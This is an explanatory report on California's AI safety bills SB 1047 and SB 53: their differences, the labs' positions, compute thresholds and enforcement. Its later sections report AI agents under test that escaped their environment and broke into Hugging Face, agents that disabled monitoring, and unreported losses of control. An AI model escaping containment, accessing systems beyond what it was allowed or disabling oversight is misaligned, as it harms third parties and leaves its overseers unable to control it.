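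### Could amendments have saved the bill?

The August amendments did little to meet Newsom's objections because Wiener had negotiated over other issues, including fines, perjury, a new state office and the legal standard of care. Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models when describing the bill in his veto message, but he did not give it as a reason for the veto. He also did not object to the audits, the customer checks or the 72-hour deadline.

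Wiener could have made the bill depend less on size by removing the $100 million minimum, or by letting the state add cheaper models that performed dangerously in tests. But the minimum was meant to reassure start-ups, and removing it would have given them a real reason to oppose the bill. He could also have postponed the main duties until an expert group had studied the risks. That might have satisfied Newsom's demand for evidence, but it would have left developers without binding rules for longer.

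Wiener would have had to write a different bill to meet the objection about how models are used. SB 1047 would have required developers to look for dangerous abilities before they released a model, when they could not know every way people would use it.

*Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article in Transformer, explained the veto differently, as Newsom giving in to the technology industry. If so, perhaps no amendment acceptable to Wiener would have been enough. The industry's opposition was intense, but that alone does not prove why Newsom vetoed the bill, and companies that wanted only federal rules did not welcome his support for state regulation.

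The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, though that would have been unusual (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The Senate had approved the final text with more than the 27 votes needed, but the Assembly vote was five short of the required 54, even by the higher count of 49 to 15 that Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

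## How does SB 53 differ from SB 1047, and how did it fare in its first year?

SB 53 makes large AI developers publish a safety plan and follow it, but it sets almost no standard for how good the plan must be. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care. Wiener based much of the narrower law on a report that Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

### The California report

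Newsom gave the task to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill, but set out eight principles that followed a "trust but verify" approach.

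The California Report on Frontier AI Policy found that AI companies disclosed too little about their data, safety practices, testing before release and the effects of their models afterwards. It called for developers to publish more, and for legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers who evaluate models, so that outsiders could check what developers published.

They also recommended a system for reporting incidents, since even a perfect safety policy cannot prevent every accident. Existing agencies might be able to act on many of the reports without new powers over AI. They called thresholds based on computation or numbers of users "often imperfect but necessary", and said officials needed a way to update the numbers or use a different measure.

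Newsom had said in his veto message that regulation should rest on evidence. Bommasani and colleagues agreed, but they counted modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harms that had already happened. By that standard, a legislature would not have to wait for a disaster before regulating, which was close to Wiener's position.

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. In July 2025 Wiener added disclosure rules that drew on the report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

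### The two bills compared

The Legislature changed SB 53 again on 5 September 2025, so the enacted law differs from the version that Assembly committees analysed in July. The table compares the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) with the final text of SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million |
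| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Main duties | Follow a safety and security protocol, take reasonable care, and withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
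| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to carry out a full shutdown | No requirement |
| Liability for harm | The Attorney General could seek damages, and a court would consider the quality of the protocol | Nothing beyond existing law |
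| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then up to 30%. For safety violations, only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, even without harm |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework before anyone is hurt, a power that the August 2024 amendments had mostly removed from SB 1047. But only the Attorney General can seek the fines, and they are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to it.

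A developer can also lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The framework has to describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model and protects its weights from theft, but the company chooses the tests and the results it will accept. A company with a demanding framework therefore has more ways to break the law than one with a vague one. Critics, customers and employees can read both frameworks and complain about the vague one, which is the main reason to expect disclosure to help.

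### What the Legislature dropped

The July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the version that reached Newsom did not. Large developers must now disclose how they use outside evaluators and how much those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but they can report no involvement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

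Without audits, the state has few ways to verify what companies publish. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but officials will often need someone inside the company to tell them a statement is false.

The critics' complaint about whistleblowers is therefore serious. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. The enacted text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered, and an engineer on another team who notices a problem.

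The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The second condition is hard to meet because the law defines catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

"Illusion" is too strong, however, because other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report what they reasonably believe to be a crime or a regulatory violation. That law doesn't protect them when they report a danger that breaks no rule, which could happen often because SB 53 has so few safety rules.

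### Anthropic's 2024 proposal and the labs' positions

SB 53 requires AI developers to publish safety protocols and penalizes them for ignoring or misstating those protocols, much as Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 in July 2024. It omits the third part of Anthropic's proposal, which would have made developers liable when a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

The omission matters because the prospect of liability was meant to discourage weak protocols. In its findings, the California Legislature said that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law does not require them to do so. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

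The resemblance does not prove that Wiener copied Anthropic. Several developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the California report had recommended disclosure on separate grounds. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists three advocacy groups as SB 53's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. Amodei had written much the same about SB 1047.

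OpenAI did not support the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law meets a small part of that request by letting the state accept a federal system for reporting incidents in place of its own.

Meta was friendlier to SB 53 than it had been to SB 1047 in 2024. That September, a spokesperson called the new bill a step in the right direction, though Meta wanted improvements. Google took no prominent position of its own, but the Chamber of Progress, a trade group it helps fund, lobbied against the bill.

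The companies had less to oppose in SB 53 than in SB 1047. SB 53 did not let California block a model's release, and it did not make Meta responsible for what other people did with downloaded copies of its models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. State officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

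The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. The break-in injured nobody, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported.

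A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade its controls, even if nobody is hurt. This requirement comes closer to the events of July, but it applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. A stricter regulator might have argued that a test of hacking skill was not designed to provoke an escape.

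On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) noted that no other major lab had yet called for changes to the law.

SB 53 partly covers unreleased models. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, and the developer must send the state regular summaries of its assessments. But the public does not see those summaries, and the reports that accompany new models are not due until release.

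OpenAI had argued in 2024 for leaving catastrophic risks to Washington, so its request was a large change. The request was also narrow, because it would have defined serious incidents as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That definition fits the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly, but it would not cover an agent that attacked only its developer's systems. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

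Wiener told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047. SB 1047 would probably have done better on reporting, because it defined a safety incident as one that raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. It would also have required OpenAI to have a way to shut the agents down.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Its duty to assess a model before use did not apply when the developer was only training or evaluating it. SB 1047 also used the same compute threshold as SB 53 and added a minimum cost. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If the agents' models were below that threshold, SB 1047 would not have covered them either.

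The safety rules that Newsom ordered from state agencies in September cannot rewrite SB 53's definitions, which only the Legislature can change.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but apparently not under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both legal grounds are much older than any AI law. Neither Xinhua nor Boone lists SB 53 among the grounds of the complaint.

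Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major lab had identified.

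SB 53 has its own ban on misleading statements, but it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, and it excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law provides for fines but does not give the Attorney General a specific power to make a developer change how it tests models, which Bonta wants the court to order. He is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total could be large if the court counts each misled customer separately.

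The lawsuit gives some support to people who argued in 2024 that existing law already applied to AI. It doesn't show that existing law is enough, since the court hasn't yet decided whether risky AI development can be a public nuisance. Bonta also sued four months after the break-in, whereas incident reports are meant to warn officials within days.

### Most new Claude models fell below the threshold

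A more basic problem emerged in December, when Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the year's Claude models had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

The problem remains despite the way SB 53 counts compute. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has become a large part of training, so a figure that left it out would have been little help in applying the law. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that its figure included this later training.

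It is not certain which models built from earlier ones count as frontier models, because SB 53 adds the compute used to modify a model to the compute used for the original, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown for each model. On the plainest reading, though, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not frontier models under the law.

SB 53 might still apply to Anthropic. A company with enough revenue must publish a framework if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Anthropic's largest models still exceeded it. But the duties to publish a report at release and to report critical safety incidents apply only to frontier models. If a Claude model below the threshold caused a serious incident, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to tell the state.

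SB 53's definitions are slow to correct. Each year from 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes, but the Legislature has to pass them, whereas SB 1047 would have left the compute threshold to a state agency. The Legislature wrote in its findings that models "behind the frontier" might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require more legislation, but it does not seem to have expected models at the frontier to fall below that threshold within a year.

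Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it now recommends 10^25. The company expects the lower number to affect it more than most rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently. McCandlish also told regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up AI research, according to 凤凰网.

In response to Amodei's call for a federal law, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. His objection would be weaker if SB 53 were changed to use this threshold, because the $500 million revenue test would still exempt small companies from most duties. The threshold could also become outdated if training keeps getting more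 efficient.

### Wiener's request for a verified agreement

SB 53 gives California no power to slow AI development, so the pacing agreement that Wiener and other legislators proposed to the labs in September 2026 would be voluntary. In November, Wiener won the election to succeed Nancy Pelosi in Congress, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

The labs have since begun to discuss how to measure such a pace. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. He suggested that the labs adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and that each lab not cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures,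 but warned that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that a lab could stay within a limit on loss and still make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

Pachocki's plan relies on each lab to keep its own commitment, whereas Wiener had asked for outside checks. Anthropic's disclosure makes checking harder. Inspectors can look for very large computing clusters, but backslashN worried that developers might soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. A commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and estimated that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would still take about 10^26 operations.
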